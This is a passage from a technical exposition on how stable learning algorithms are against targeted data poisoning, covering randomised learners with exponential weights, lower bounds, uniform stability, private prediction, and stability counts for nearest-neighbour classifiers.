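Pr( L_r(S′)(x) ≠ L_r(S)(x) ) ≤ Pr( L_r(S)(x) ≠ y ) + Pr( L_r(S′)(x) ≠ y )

The adversary could submit either S or S′, so each term on the right is at most the largest error probability the adversary can cause. Averaging gives λ ≤ 2 × adversarial loss.

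A deterministic learner avoids the factor of 2 because the adversary can always submit whichever sample leads to the wrong prediction. When the learner uses bits r that are hidden from the adversary, S may be the adversary's better choice for half of the values of r and S′ for the other half, but the adversary has to choose one sample without knowing r.

We can restore the lower half by changing how the learner uses its random bits. Let q(S, x) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 at x after training on S. The new learner draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 exactly when u ≤ q(S, x), which leaves its error probabilities unchanged. If the runs on S and S′ share u, their predictions differ only when u falls between q(S, x) and q(S′, x), which has probability |q(S, x) − q(S′, x)|. The error probabilities on S and S′ differ by this same amount, whichever label is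 correct. Both error probabilities are nonnegative, so the larger one is at least their difference, and therefore λ ≤ adversarial loss.

No other way of using random bits with the same probabilities q gives a smaller λ. This one also matches Hanneke and colleagues' description of a randomised learner as a number q between 0 and 1 with loss |q − y|.

The table compares four learners on a fair coin with a budget of 1%. All of them have a clean loss of 0.5.

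| Learner | λ | Adversarial loss, hidden bits | Adversarial loss, visible bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a random toss | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Predicts 1 if u ≤ the share of ones | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Flips a fair bit by the parity of the labels | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Predicts 1 if u ≤ 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learners in the first two rows predict 1 with the same probability as each other on every sample, and so do the learners in the last two rows. Within each pair, the learners differ only in how they use the random bits.

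The first row also shows that ε + λ, here 0.51, need not bound the loss when the adversary can see the random bits r. For the bound to hold in that case, λ must also cover adversaries who choose S′ after seeing r. Fixing r makes the learner deterministic, so both halves of the bound then hold for each r and therefore on average.

The main theorem of Chornomaz and colleagues needs only the upper half. Its proof uses that half to add a bound on λ to a bound on the clean excess loss, and its learner already compares a shared u with q(S, x).

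### From random subsamples to random hypotheses

For a single coin, a simple randomised learner already works. It draws about 1/η tosses from the sample at random and predicts the majority among them. With a budget of 1%, it could draw 101 tosses, of which about one has been altered on average. That toss can change the majority only if the other 100 split exactly 50 to 50, which happens about 8% of the time with a fair coin. The adversarial loss is therefore about 0.58, compared with 0.98 for a majority vote over all 10,000 tosses.

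This method does not extend to every hypothesis class, because a learner can be much more sensitive to false examples than a majority vote is. The smallest-positive learner, for example, errs if its training data contains even one copy of the target falsely labeled positive. If the adversary makes such copies 1% of the sample, a random draw of 100 examples includes at least one about 63% of the time.

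Chornomaz and colleagues instead make the choice of hypothesis itself random. Suppose the class has m hypotheses, and write err(h) for the fraction of the training sample that h mislabels. The learner picks h with probability

exp(−t · err(h)) / W

where W is the sum of exp(−t · err(h)) over all m hypotheses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. (Research on differential privacy uses the same rule under the name exponential mechanism.)

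The number t sets how strongly the learner favours low training error. At t = 0, it picks uniformly and ignores its data, so λ = 0. As t grows, it comes closer to always picking a hypothesis with the fewest errors, which is accurate on clean data but fragile when labels are noisy. Chornomaz and colleagues choose

t = √(log m / η)

where log is the natural logarithm. A larger budget for the adversary means a smaller t, and so a learner that reacts less to its data.

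### Why the weighted choice is stable

Replacing a fraction η of the sample changes each hypothesis's training error by at most η. Each weight exp(−t · err(h)) therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(tη), and so does their sum W. The probability of picking any given hypothesis then changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη). From this, Chornomaz and colleagues derive

λ ≤ 4tη = 4√(η log m)

for the version of the learner that compares u with q(S, x).

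A slightly different calculation makes this bound eight times smaller. The odds of predicting 1 at x are the total weight of the hypotheses that predict 1 there, divided by the total weight of those that predict 0. Each total changes by a factor of at most e^(tη), so the log-odds change by at most 2tη. A probability changes at most a quarter as fast as its log-odds, which gives λ ≤ tη/2 = √(η log m)/2.

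### Why it is still accurate

The learner sometimes picks a bad hypothesis, and if there are many of them, their small weights can add up. Jensen's inequality limits the damage. Since the exponential function is convex, e raised to t times the average training error is at most the average of exp(t · err(h)) over the learner's random choice. In that average, the factor exp(t · err(h)) cancels the weight exp(−t · err(h)) for every h, leaving

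m / W

The sum W is at least as large as the weight of the best hypothesis, so taking logarithms gives

average training error ≤ lowest training error + (log m)/t

With the chosen t, the second term is √(η log m).

Training error also differs from the true error by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all m hypotheses at once, bounds the cost of this, and the result is

clean excess loss ≤ √(η log m) + 4√(log(2m)/n)

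A larger t improves accuracy, because it lowers (log m)/t, but it also raises the bound on λ, which is proportional to tη. The chosen t makes both terms of order √(η log m).

### A thousand hypotheses and a million records

Suppose the lender chooses among m = 1,000 cutoffs and has n = 1,000,000 records, and an adversary can replace 100 of them, so η = 0.0001. Then t is about 263. A cutoff whose training error is one percentage point above the best has about 7% of the best cutoff's weight. If the other 999 cutoffs were all 2.6 percentage points worse than the best, their combined weight would equal the best cutoff's. Replacing the 100 records can change the relative weight of two cutoffs by at most about 5%.

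The published bounds give

- λ ≤ 4 × 0.0263 ≈ 0.105
- clean excess loss ≤ 0.0263 + 0.0110 ≈ 0.037
- excess loss under attack ≤ 0.105 + 0.037 ≈ 0.14

The sharper bound on λ is 0.013, which lowers the total to about 0.05.

If the adversary can replace 1% of the records, the published bound on λ alone is 1.05, so it gives no guarantee. With the sharper bound, the total is about 0.41, which is hardly better than tossing a fair coin for each applicant, where the excess loss is at most 0.5 under any attack.

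These bounds hold for every distribution, and the actual loss can be far lower. If scores are uniform and every borrower with a score of 0.5 or more repays, the learner with t = 263 usually picks a cutoff within a few thousandths of 0.5. Its clean loss is about 0.0038 and its λ is at most about 0.00015. But when labels have no noise, as here, choosing at random mostly adds errors. The deterministic lender that minimises training errors has an adversarial loss of about 0.0004, roughly a tenth of the random learner's clean loss.

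### Back to the biased coin

With only two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1", the weighted choice has a simple form. If a share f of the tosses are ones, the learner predicts 1 with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−t(2f − 1)))

For a budget of 1%, t = √(log 2 / 0.01) ≈ 8.3. At f = 0.5, q is 0.5. The adversary can move f to 0.49 or 0.51, which moves q only to about 0.46 or 0.54. Therefore, λ is about 0.04 for a fair coin, compared with 0.95 for majority vote. The table shows the losses for 10,000 tosses.

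| Bias p | OPT | Majority vote: adversarial loss | Weighted choice: clean loss | Weighted choice: adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The weighted choice does slightly worse than majority vote on most coins, but it doesn't collapse at any coin bias. Its excess loss under attack peaks at about 0.066, near p = 0.55. About half of that comes from picking the less likely side on clean data, and the rest from the attack.

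Random predictions also help against adversaries who do not know the target, though not as much. Blanc showed that under malicious noise they halve the best achievable error, from η/(1 − η) to η/(2(1 − η)).

### Infinite hypothesis classes

The bound √(η log m) is useless for an infinite class, such as all cutoffs on a line. Chornomaz and colleagues deal with this by first reducing the class to a finite set of representatives, called a cover. The learner works as follows:

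1. Split the sample into two halves.
2. Draw about √(d/(4η)) examples at random from the first half.
3. Sort the hypotheses into groups that label all the drawn points identically, and keep one hypothesis from each group.
4. Apply the weighted random choice to these representatives, measuring training error on the second half.

Step 3 uses the points but not their labels. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label k points in at most about (ek/d)^d ways, so the logarithm of the number of representatives is at most about d log(ek/d). VC dimension therefore replaces log m, up to a logarithmic factor.

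With k points in the draw, two hypotheses in the same group typically disagree on at most about d/k of the distribution, up to a logarithmic factor, so the best representative is nearly as good as the best hypothesis in the class. A larger k reduces this disagreement but makes the draw more likely to include an altered example, which would let the adversary influence the choice of representatives. The probability of that is of order kη. Setting d/k equal to kη gives k = √(d/η), which makes both quantities √(dη).

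This argument needs a good estimate of how many points a cover requires. The usual approach ensures that the sample measures the disagreement between every pair of hypotheses to within α, which takes about d/α² points. Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019), in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, showed that about d/α points are enough. The cover only has to separate hypotheses that disagree on more than α of the distribution, and a pair like that agrees on all k points with probability at most (1 − α)^k, which becomes small once k is a few times 1/α. With d/α² points, the same compromise would give an excess loss of order (dη)^(1/3), or about 0.046 instead of 0.01 when dη = 0.0001. (Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, had already combined a cover from a random subsample with exponential weights, to limit the effect of any single example.)

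For η < 1/(4d) and n ≥ 1/η, the resulting bounds are

- λ ≤ 4√(dη) · log(e/(dη))
- clean excess loss ≤ 32√(dη) · log(e/(dη))
- excess loss under attack ≤ 36√(dη) · log(e/(dη))

(All the altered examples may lie in one half, where they make up a fraction 2η. The printed proof allows for this but drops the factor of 2 when it applies the bound for finite classes. The sharper bound on λ more than makes up for the difference.)

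These constants are so large that the last bound is below 1 only if dη is less than about 0.000004. With d = 10 and one altered example in ten million, the learner draws 5,000 points and the bound is about 0.53. There may also be around 10³¹ representatives, so computing all their weights is infeasible. For some classes, the learner can draw a hypothesis without computing every weight. If the lender sets a separate cutoff in each of ten regions, the total number of errors is the sum over the regions, so the weights multiply and the learner can draw the ten cutoffs independently. The theorem covers how much data learning requires, not how much computing time.

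The voting learner of Hanneke and colleagues is still preferable when labels are nearly noise-free. Its adversarial loss is at most a constant multiple of OPT, plus a term of order dη, which is much smaller than √(dη) when dη is small. The weighted random choice is better once OPT is large compared with √(dη), because its bound does not multiply OPT by a constant.

### Why no learner can do much better

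The lower bound again starts with a single coin. Let F(p) be the probability that a learner predicts 1 after training on clean tosses with bias p. On a fair coin, suppose the adversary alters the sample so that it looks like tosses with bias 0.5 − η when the target label is 1, and bias 0.5 + η when it is 0. The learner's excess loss is then

½ · [ F(0.5 + η) − F(0.5 − η) ]

For any other bias p, the same expression with p in place of 0.5 is a lower bound on the excess loss. A learner therefore has high excess loss wherever F rises steeply. But if F does not rise enough, the learner predicts badly on clean data.

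For a shift of η = 0.01 and nine coins with biases 0.42, 0.44, ..., 0.58, the intervals from 0.01 below to 0.01 above each bias exactly cover the range from 0.41 to 0.59. If F rises by Δ = F(0.59) − F(0.41) over that range, the average excess loss over the nine coins is at least Δ/18.

Without an attack, the excess loss is 0.18 · (1 − F(0.59)) at bias 0.59 and 0.18 · F(0.41) at bias 0.41, which averages 0.09 · (1 − Δ). If Δ is at least 0.62, the average excess loss on the nine attacked coins is at least 0.034. If Δ is smaller, the average excess loss on the two outer coins is at least 0.034 even without an attack. So every learner has an excess loss of at least 0.034 on one of these eleven coins, while the weighted choice guarantees an excess loss of at most about 0.066 on every coin.

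For a large sample, a shift very slightly smaller than 0.01 keeps the adversary within a 1% budget.

The same argument gives order √η for any small η. The range has to extend about √η to each side of 0.5, because wrong predictions on coins closer to 0.5 than that add too little error. The range contains about 1/√η intervals of width 2η, so F must rise by about √η across a typical interval.

For a class of VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues use d coins, one for each of d points that the class can label in every possible way. Each coin supplies about n/d of the examples. The adversary makes all its changes to the target's coin, where it can alter a fraction dη of the tosses, so √η becomes √(dη).

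The proof must prevent the learner from using the other coins to work out the target coin's bias. If all d coins had the same bias, for example, the learner could pool their tosses, and altering one coin's tosses would have little effect. The proof therefore draws each bias independently from a fixed list like the eleven above, so the other coins give no information about the target coin's bias. Every learner has a large average excess loss over these draws, so for each learner there is some set of biases on which its excess loss is large.

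The excess loss is therefore at least √(dη)/36 when η < 1/d and n is at least (6/η) · log(64/√(dη)). On smaller samples, the excess loss is already about this large with clean data, up to logarithmic factors. The published upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 1,296 · log(e/(dη)), so they determine how the loss grows with d and η, up to the logarithm, but not its actual size.

### Why seeing the random bits need not help the adversary

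Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any randomised learner has a counterpart whose loss when the adversary sees its random bits is no higher than the original's loss when the bits are hidden. This holds even though an adversary who sees the bits seems to face a deterministic learner, and every deterministic learner has a coin on which it fails almost completely. The counterpart predicts 1 when u ≤ q(S, x), where u is a random number drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and visible to the adversary, and q(S, x) is the probability that the original learner predicts 1 on x after training on S.

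The adversary can choose its best sample without knowing u. Suppose the target's label is 1. The adversary wins if it can find a sample S′ within its budget with q(S′, x) < u, so its best choice is the sample within budget that minimizes q(S′, x). If the label is 0, its best choice is the one that maximizes q(S′, x). Knowing u would only tell the adversary whether the attack will succeed.

When the bits are hidden, the original learner is as safe as its counterpart, since their prediction probabilities are the same. The original also always outputs a function from the class, because it picks a single hypothesis, while the counterpart may output a function outside the class. For cutoffs on a line, the two learners do not differ. In that case q(S, x) is the probability that the random cutoff lies at or below x, so comparing it with u amounts to drawing a cutoff from the same distribution. For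 halfspaces in the plane, the points where q(S, x) is at least u may form a region with a bent boundary, which is not a halfspace.

The coin game shows why this does not contradict the impossibility result for deterministic learners. Once u is known, the weighted choice with t ≈ 8.3 predicts 1 exactly when the share of ones reaches a threshold, which is about 37% for u = 0.1, 50% for u = 0.5, and about 63% for u = 0.9. Each threshold gives a deterministic rule that fails on coins with a bias close to it. But the adversary must pick the coin before the learner draws u. If it picks a fair coin, a 1% budget can reverse the prediction only when the threshold is between 49% and 51%, which is true for about 8% of the values of u. The adversary wins almost every time for those values and half the time for the rest, which gives the adversarial loss of 0.54 in the table.

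An adversary who could pick the coin after seeing u would choose one with the required bias and nearly always win. The lender must therefore draw u independently of the population it serves. If all applicants share the same u, an unlucky draw exposes everyone with the same description at once. Drawing a separate u for each applicant spreads that risk without changing the average loss.

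## Uniform stability, private prediction and other notions of stability

Theorists studied the stability of learners long before anyone applied it to poisoning, mostly to explain why a function that does well on its training data also does well on new data. Later work on privacy and on repeatable research added other notions of stability. The notions differ in how many training examples change, who picks the changes, and whether the guarantee holds on average or for every sample and test point.

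| Notion | Examples that change | Who picks the changes | Samples and test points covered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability | One | Chance | Average | Training error close to true error |
| Uniform stability | One | An adversary | All | The same, without assumptions about the data |
| Private prediction | One | An adversary | All | Predictions reveal little about any one record |
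| Pointwise replicability | All n | Chance | Average samples, every test point | A repeated study gives the same prediction |
| Insertion-stability | Any number of correct additions | An adversary | All | Correct additions cause no new errors |
| Prediction stability | Up to ηn | An adversary who knows the target | Average | With low clean loss, robustness to targeted poisoning |

### One random replacement

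Hanneke and colleagues compare prediction stability with a notion they credit to Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002). This notion measures how often the prediction at a random test point changes when a fresh random example replaces the one in a fixed position of a random sample S.

This probability is at most the value of λ for a budget of one example. The new sample differs from S in at most one position, so the adversary could have chosen it as S′. Therefore, whenever the random replacement changes the prediction, some S′ within the budget changes it, and λ is the probability that such an S′ exists.

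The two numbers can differ greatly. When the smallest-positive learner has 7,000 examples, a random replacement changes its prediction only if the smallest positive point is the outgoing or the incoming example and the test point is the next smallest. There are 7,002 points, counting the fresh example and the test point, so the probability of a change is about 2/(7,002 × 7,001), or one in 24.5 million. The learner's λ with one replacement is about 0.5.

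Hanneke and colleagues give two reasons why prediction stability is the stronger condition. The adversary picks the position after seeing the test point, and it may change more than one example. A third reason, which has the largest effect here, is that the adversary also chooses the new example. If it could pick the position but had to accept a random replacement, it could do little more than remove the smallest positive example, which changes about one prediction in 7,000.

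With a fair coin, the gap between random and adversarial replacement is smaller at first. In 10,000 tosses, one random replacement changes the majority about 0.4% of the time. An adversary can change it 1.6% of the time with one replacement and 95% of the time with 100. Near-ties make deterministic learners easy to poison in the same way. Rubinstein and Simma (2010), in *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied how stability to one random replacement improves with more data when a learner picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors from a finite class. Kutin and Niyogi had shown that if one hypothesis is strictly best, the chance that the replacement changes the learner's choice falls exponentially with the number of examples, n. Rubinstein and Simma proved that if several hypotheses tie for best, it falls only as 1/√n.

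### Stability and generalisation

Let U be a fresh random example. If the learner trains on a sample S and we test it on U, its average loss is the true error. If we then replace another example in S with U and train again, U is a training example like any other, so the average loss on U is the training error. The expected gap between true error and training error is therefore the average drop in loss on U when U enters the sample. Rubinstein and Simma call a learner cross-validation stable if the change in loss on U is rarely large.

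The constant learner has, on average, no gap between its training error and its true error. If half of all points are positive, its true error is 50%, and its training error on 7,000 examples is 50%, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. The learner is still useless, because it predicts no better than random guessing.

The remedy is to require a low training error as well. The best hypothesis in the class has an average training error of OPT, so the lowest training error in the class is at most OPT on average. If the learner's training error is within a of the lowest, and the gap is at most γ, then

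clean loss ≤ OPT + a + γ

The constant learner has γ = 0 but a ≈ 0.5. Stability here helps to prove that the clean loss is low, whereas under poisoning λ is added to the clean loss.

### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff also introduced a much stricter condition. With q(S, x) again the probability of predicting 1 at x, a learner is γ-uniformly stable if

|q(S, x) − q(S′, x)| ≤ γ

for every x and every two samples S and S′ that differ in one example. No distribution appears in the definition, so the bound holds even for samples that would never occur.

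For a deterministic learner, q is always 0 or 1, so the smallest possible γ is also 0 or 1. If it is 0, the learner ignores its data, because a series of single replacements can turn any sample into any other. A majority vote of seven smallest-positive learners therefore has a γ of 1, the worst value, because some samples split the vote four to three and one replacement can then flip it. Yet on the threshold task, one replacement can change fewer than one in 1,700 of the vote's predictions. Uniform stability is informative only for learners that use random bits or output a confidence between 0 and 1.

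When the data are n coin flips, a learner that predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of ones has γ = 1/n. No learner that predicts 0 on all zeros and 1 on all ones can have a smaller γ. Changing the zeros to ones one at a time takes n replacements and raises q, the probability of predicting 1, from 0 to 1, so at least one replacement must raise q by at least 1/n.

If k examples change, we can change them one at a time, and q moves by at most kγ. For a learner that predicts 1 when a shared random number u is at most q(S, x), this gives

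λ ≤ kγ

The comparison with u is necessary because a learner that predicts the XOR of a fair random bit and the parity of its training labels is perfectly uniformly stable but has λ = 1.

### The learner of Dagan and Feldman

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2010 that every learnable class has a uniformly stable learner. As Dagan and Feldman describe it, the proof averages models trained on disjoint parts of the sample, which takes about d/(γα²) examples for an excess loss of α. Dagan and Feldman's own learner needs far fewer. Like the learner of Chornomaz and colleagues, it builds a cover from a random subset of the examples and uses exponential weights, but it does not split the sample in half. It picks γn/2 of the n examples for the cover and gives each hypothesis h in the cover the weight exp(−γn · err(h)/8), where err(h) is the training error on the whole sample.

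Suppose we replace one example. The random pick includes that example with probability at most γ/2, in which case the list of hypotheses may change completely. Otherwise the list stays the same, and by the earlier argument for exponential weights, the probability of choosing any hypothesis changes by a factor of at most e^(γ/4). This changes q by at most e^(γ/4) − 1, which is below γ/2. Together, the two cases change q by at most γ.

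For accuracy, the cover again needs about d/α examples. Since the pick has γn/2 examples, n must be of order d/(γα). Ordinary agnostic learning takes another d/α², so up to constants and logarithms

n ≈ d/(γα) + d/α²

With d = 10, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.001, this is about 204,000 examples, compared with 4 million for averaging. If γ = α, both terms are d/α². Any agnostic learner needs that many examples, so stability at that level requires essentially no extra data.

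### From single changes to poisoning

For a given n, the smallest γ that the formula allows is about d/(nα). An adversary who replaces ηn examples can then achieve at most

λ ≤ ηn · d/(nα) = ηd/α

The sample size cancels. Adding the clean excess loss gives

excess loss under attack ≤ α + ηd/α

Lowering α makes the learner more accurate but less stable. The sum is smallest at α = √(ηd), where it is 2√(ηd). If d = 10 and the adversary can replace one example in 100,000, the best α is 0.01 and the total is 0.02. Halving or doubling α raises the total to 0.025. At the best α, the other term, d/α², is 1/η, so the sample only has to be large enough for the adversary to be able to replace one example.

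This matches the optimal agnostic rate of Chornomaz and colleagues up to constants and logarithmic factors. Even the random picks have the same size, since γn/2 equals √(d/(4η)) at the best α. Dagan and Feldman remark that uniform stability gives some protection against targeted poisoning but do not quantify it. A few more lines of argument from their 2020 theorem would thus have answered a question that Hanneke and colleagues left open in 2022.

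The same sum cannot reach the realizable rate of ηd. Dagan and Feldman proved that if a γ-uniformly stable learner has an average loss of at most α ≤ 1/4 on every realizable distribution, then n ≥ (d − 1)/(8γα). So γ is at least (d − 1)/(8nα), and the bound on the loss under attack is at least

α + η(d − 1)/(8α) ≥ √(η(d − 1)/2)

With d = 10 and a budget of one example in a million, no uniformly stable learner can get a guarantee below about 0.21% in this way, whereas Stable Partition and Vote guarantees 0.042%.

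The difference comes from rare points. Suppose a total probability of 4α is spread evenly over d − 1 points, so that each has about 4αn/(d − 1) copies in the sample. To keep its loss at α, the learner must be right about three quarters of the time on these points, whichever label the copies carry. Relabelling all copies of a point must then move q from about 1/4 to about 3/4, so each single change must move it by about (d − 1)/(8αn) on average. A random test point is one of these rare points only with probability 4α, so λ gives their large changes only that weight, while kγ counts the worst change at every test point.

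### Private prediction

Research on privacy offers a bound on ratios instead of differences, which avoids this waste. In *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, Dwork and Feldman (2018) considered models that users can reach only through an interface, as with credit bureaus. Even this limited access can leak data. Shokri and colleagues had shown that someone could find out whether a given record was in the training data just by querying prediction services from Amazon and Google.

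A learner gives τ-private prediction if

Pr[ L(S)(x) = y ] ≤ e^τ · Pr[ L(S′)(x) = y ]

for every x, every label y and every two samples that differ in one example. (Papers on privacy usually write ε for τ, and often add a small constant to the right-hand side. With τ = 0 only that constant remains, and the definition becomes uniform stability.) Standard differential privacy demands the same of the entire trained function, which can be much harder. For cutoffs on a line it is impossible with any finite sample, but private prediction needs only about 1/(τα) examples in the realizable setting.

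The learner that copies a random toss shows why a small difference is not enough for privacy. If a file of 10,000 tosses contains a single 1, the learner predicts 1 with probability 0.0001. Without that toss, it never predicts 1. The two probabilities differ by only 0.0001, but anyone who sees the learner predict 1 knows that the file contains a 1. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) describes uniform stability as a form of private prediction, which is true only in the weaker sense that requires just a small difference in probabilities.

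Dagan and Feldman turn a bound on the difference between probabilities into a bound on their ratio by flipping the final prediction with probability α. Each label then has probability at least α, so if two probabilities of a label differ by at most τα, their ratio is at most 1 + τ, which is below e^τ. The noise adds at most α to the loss.

For poisoning, the ratio is useful because it applies to the probability of an error. If k examples change, that probability grows by a factor of at most e^(kτ) at every target, and averaging over samples and targets gives

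adversarial loss ≤ e^(kτ) · clean loss

With τ = 1/k, the attack multiplies the loss by at most 2.72. In the realizable setting, Dwork and Feldman achieve τ-private prediction with a clean loss of α from about d/(τα) examples. Setting τ = 1/k and solving for α gives α ≈ dk/n = ηd. This rate is optimal for the setting up to logarithmic factors, and it comes from a guarantee that covers every sample and every test point. The earlier failure therefore came from adding up worst-case differences, not from requiring a worst-case guarantee. A ratio bound keeps an error unlikely under attack if it was very unlikely before.

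Their method resembles Stable Partition and Vote, but it chooses the label at random, with odds that rise steeply with the margin of the vote. If labels are noisy, the factor e^(kτ) also multiplies OPT, so the guarantee is again a constant times OPT.

Private prediction also limits overfitting, since the average true error is at most e^τ times the average training error. Dwork and Feldman place this guarantee between those of uniform stability and differential privacy, and use it to show that their learner for cutoffs works on new data.

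### Redrawing the whole sample

Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, consider replacing every training example at once. They call a learner pointwise replicable if its predictions on any fixed test point rarely differ when it is trained on two independent samples from the same distribution, using the same random bits. A laboratory repeating a study with new data would want this property. They convert any learner into one whose predictions differ with probability at most ρ by running it about 1/ρ² times, and prove that this overhead is close to necessary.

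They also prove that the random bits are necessary. In the coin game, for example, a deterministic learner has a weak bias at which it gives different outputs on half of all pairs of independent samples.

Replicability does not protect against poisoning, because it compares functions trained on two unaltered samples. Hopkins and colleagues define an approximate version, which requires the two functions to agree on most points. On the threshold task, the smallest-positive learner meets this condition, but one planted example can change half of its predictions.

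### When correct data hurts

Two papers from 2026 consider added examples that are all correctly labelled. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026), the adversary sees the n clean examples and adds as many others as it likes. Unlike the adversary of Blum and colleagues, it does not know the test point. The learner receives all the examples in random order.

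This can ruin the one-inclusion graph algorithm, the base learner in Stable Partition and Vote, even though it should only help. Larsen and colleagues use 2n points, each with a partner. The true hypothesis labels everything 0, and every other hypothesis labels one point and its partner 1 and everything else 0. The data comes only from the 2n points, not from their partners.

On clean data, the true labelling has an edge to the labelling of every hypothesis whose point is present. At most one edge may point away from the true labelling, so nearly all of them point towards it, and the algorithm is nearly always right. The adversary then adds the partner of every point in the sample, correctly labelled 0. The labellings of those hypotheses now differ from the true one in two places, so they no longer share an edge with it. If the test point is new, which happens at least half the time, only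 one edge remains, and it can point either way. An algorithm that picks the direction at random therefore has an error of at least 1/4, although the VC dimension is 1.

The added examples cause errors by making the test point stand out, not through their labels. This breaks the assumption behind the algorithm's guarantee, which is that the test point could have traded places with any training example. If the adversary must choose its additions without seeing the sample, the algorithm keeps its usual guarantee of d/(n + 1).

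A learner that outputs any function from the class that makes no training errors is much safer. In the example, such a function errs on at most one of the 2n points. In general, a function that fits the whole file also fits its clean part, so Larsen and colleagues obtain a loss of order (d/n) · log(n/d) however much the adversary adds. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) reports that Mehrotra has since proved that this is the best possible guarantee over all classes of a given VC dimension d ≥ 2. Correct additions therefore increase the loss by at most a logarithmic factor if the learner is well chosen. For d = 10 and n = 7,000, that factor is between six and eight, depending on the exact form of the logarithm.

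Some classes avoid even this drawback. Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if it ignores the order of its data and if adding correctly labeled examples never makes it err on a new point. For example, consider the functions that label at most two points 1, and a learner that predicts 1 only at the positive points it has seen. It errs only on positive points it has not seen, so adding a correctly labeled example either removes one of its errors or changes nothing.

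The same idea works for every class in which the overlap of two positive regions is also the positive region of a function in the class, such as rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. The learner predicts 1 only where every function that fits the data does, and its expected loss is at most (21d + 34)/n, whatever correctly labeled examples are added to its training data. VC dimension does not determine which classes allow this. Johny compares two classes of VC dimension 2, the functions with at most two positives and a class of Mehrotra's built from projective planes. On Mehrotra's class, no insertion-stable learner matches the best possible rate on clean data.

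Insertion-stability also protects against an adversary who knows the target point and adds correct examples, because such additions can only remove points from the set of errors. A guarantee about the error rate alone would not give this protection. For example, when all labels are 0, correct additions never raise the error rate of the learner that outputs the longest interval consistent with the examples, because they only shorten the gaps between examples, but they can move its errors onto almost any chosen target point.

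Johny notes that the constant learner is also insertion-stable, since its errors never change. For thresholds, the learner that predicts 1 only where every function fitting the data predicts 1 is the smallest-positive learner. A learner can therefore be immune to the addition of any number of correctly labelled examples and still fail after the addition of a single falsely labelled one.

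## Measuring stability in nearest neighbours, neural networks and language models

So far we have calculated change probabilities on tasks with a known distribution. With real data, we have to estimate λ from a training set and some test points. This is easy for a nearest-neighbour learner, because we can count the replacements needed to change each prediction. For neural networks, we can usually only bound the answer.

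### Counting votes among nearest neighbours

A K-nearest-neighbour learner predicts the majority label among the K training examples closest to the test point. Suppose there are two labels and K is odd, so that ties cannot occur. Replacing one training example changes at most one of the K neighbours, so it takes at most one vote from the winning label. If a neighbours voted for the winner, the prediction changes once only (K − 1)/2 of those votes are left. The fewest replacements that change the prediction are therefore

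a − (K − 1)/2

Relabelling that many of the neighbours that voted for the winning label is enough to change the prediction, so an adversary who can only flip labels is as strong here as one who can replace whole examples.

Suppose the lender looks at the 21 past borrowers most similar to an applicant, and 16 of them repaid. Reversing the decision takes 16 − 10 = 6 replacements. If all 21 had repaid, it would take 11.

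To estimate λ, we compute this number for every test point and take the share of points where it is within the budget. This doesn't require the points' true labels. If the winning label has 12, 16, 19, 21 and 21 votes for five applicants, changing the decisions takes 2, 6, 9, 11 and 11 replacements. With a budget of ten, three of the five decisions can be changed, so the estimate is 60%.

Five applicants are far too few for a reliable estimate. With 10,000 random test points, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.014, whatever the true value is. If the estimate is near 2%, the usual normal approximation gives a smaller margin, about 0.003.

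This margin covers the choice of test points but not the choice of training set, so an estimate from a single training set can be far from λ. For a majority vote on 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, λ is about 0.47 with a 1% budget. But every test point gets the same prediction from a given sample, so the estimate from one sample is either 0 or 1, however many test points we use. We could split a large training set into several smaller ones and average their estimates, but this estimates λ for the smaller sample size.

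### Choosing the number of neighbours

We can calculate how K affects the learner on the task with 1,000 uniform scores and a true cutoff of 0.5. The table assumes ten replacements.

| K | Clean loss | Change probability | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 19 | 0.18% | 100% | 100% |
| 21 | 0.18% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 101 | 0.40% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 501 | 0.89% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

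Ten replacements can overturn a unanimous vote of 19 neighbours but not one of 21, and nearly all votes away from the cutoff are unanimous. Increasing K beyond 21 doesn't lower λ, but it raises the clean loss because the vote includes more borrowers from the wrong side of the cutoff.

The lender that picks the cutoff with the fewest errors has a λ of about 4% on this task, twice as high. For an applicant at 0.515, about 15 records lie between the applicant's score and the true cutoff, and replacing eight is enough to move the learned cutoff past the applicant. With K = 101, about 66 of the applicant's neighbours repaid, so reversing the decision takes about 16 replacements.

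The nearest-neighbour learner loses this advantage if the labels are noisy. If every borrower repays with probability 1/2, each prediction with K = 101 amounts to a majority vote over 101 fair coin flips, and ten replacements can change about 95% of the predictions.

Deleting examples is a much weaker attack than replacing them. When the adversary deletes a neighbour, the next-nearest example takes its place, and it usually has the same label. For an applicant at 0.6 and K = 21, reversing the decision takes about 200 deletions but only 11 replacements.

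### Experiments on handwritten digits

Gao and colleagues made such counts in 2021 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. With ten possible labels, they set each count to half the winning label's lead over the runner-up, rounded up, or to 0 if the prediction was already wrong. Their results therefore measure adversarial loss rather than λ, which treats a wrong prediction as stable if it is hard to change.

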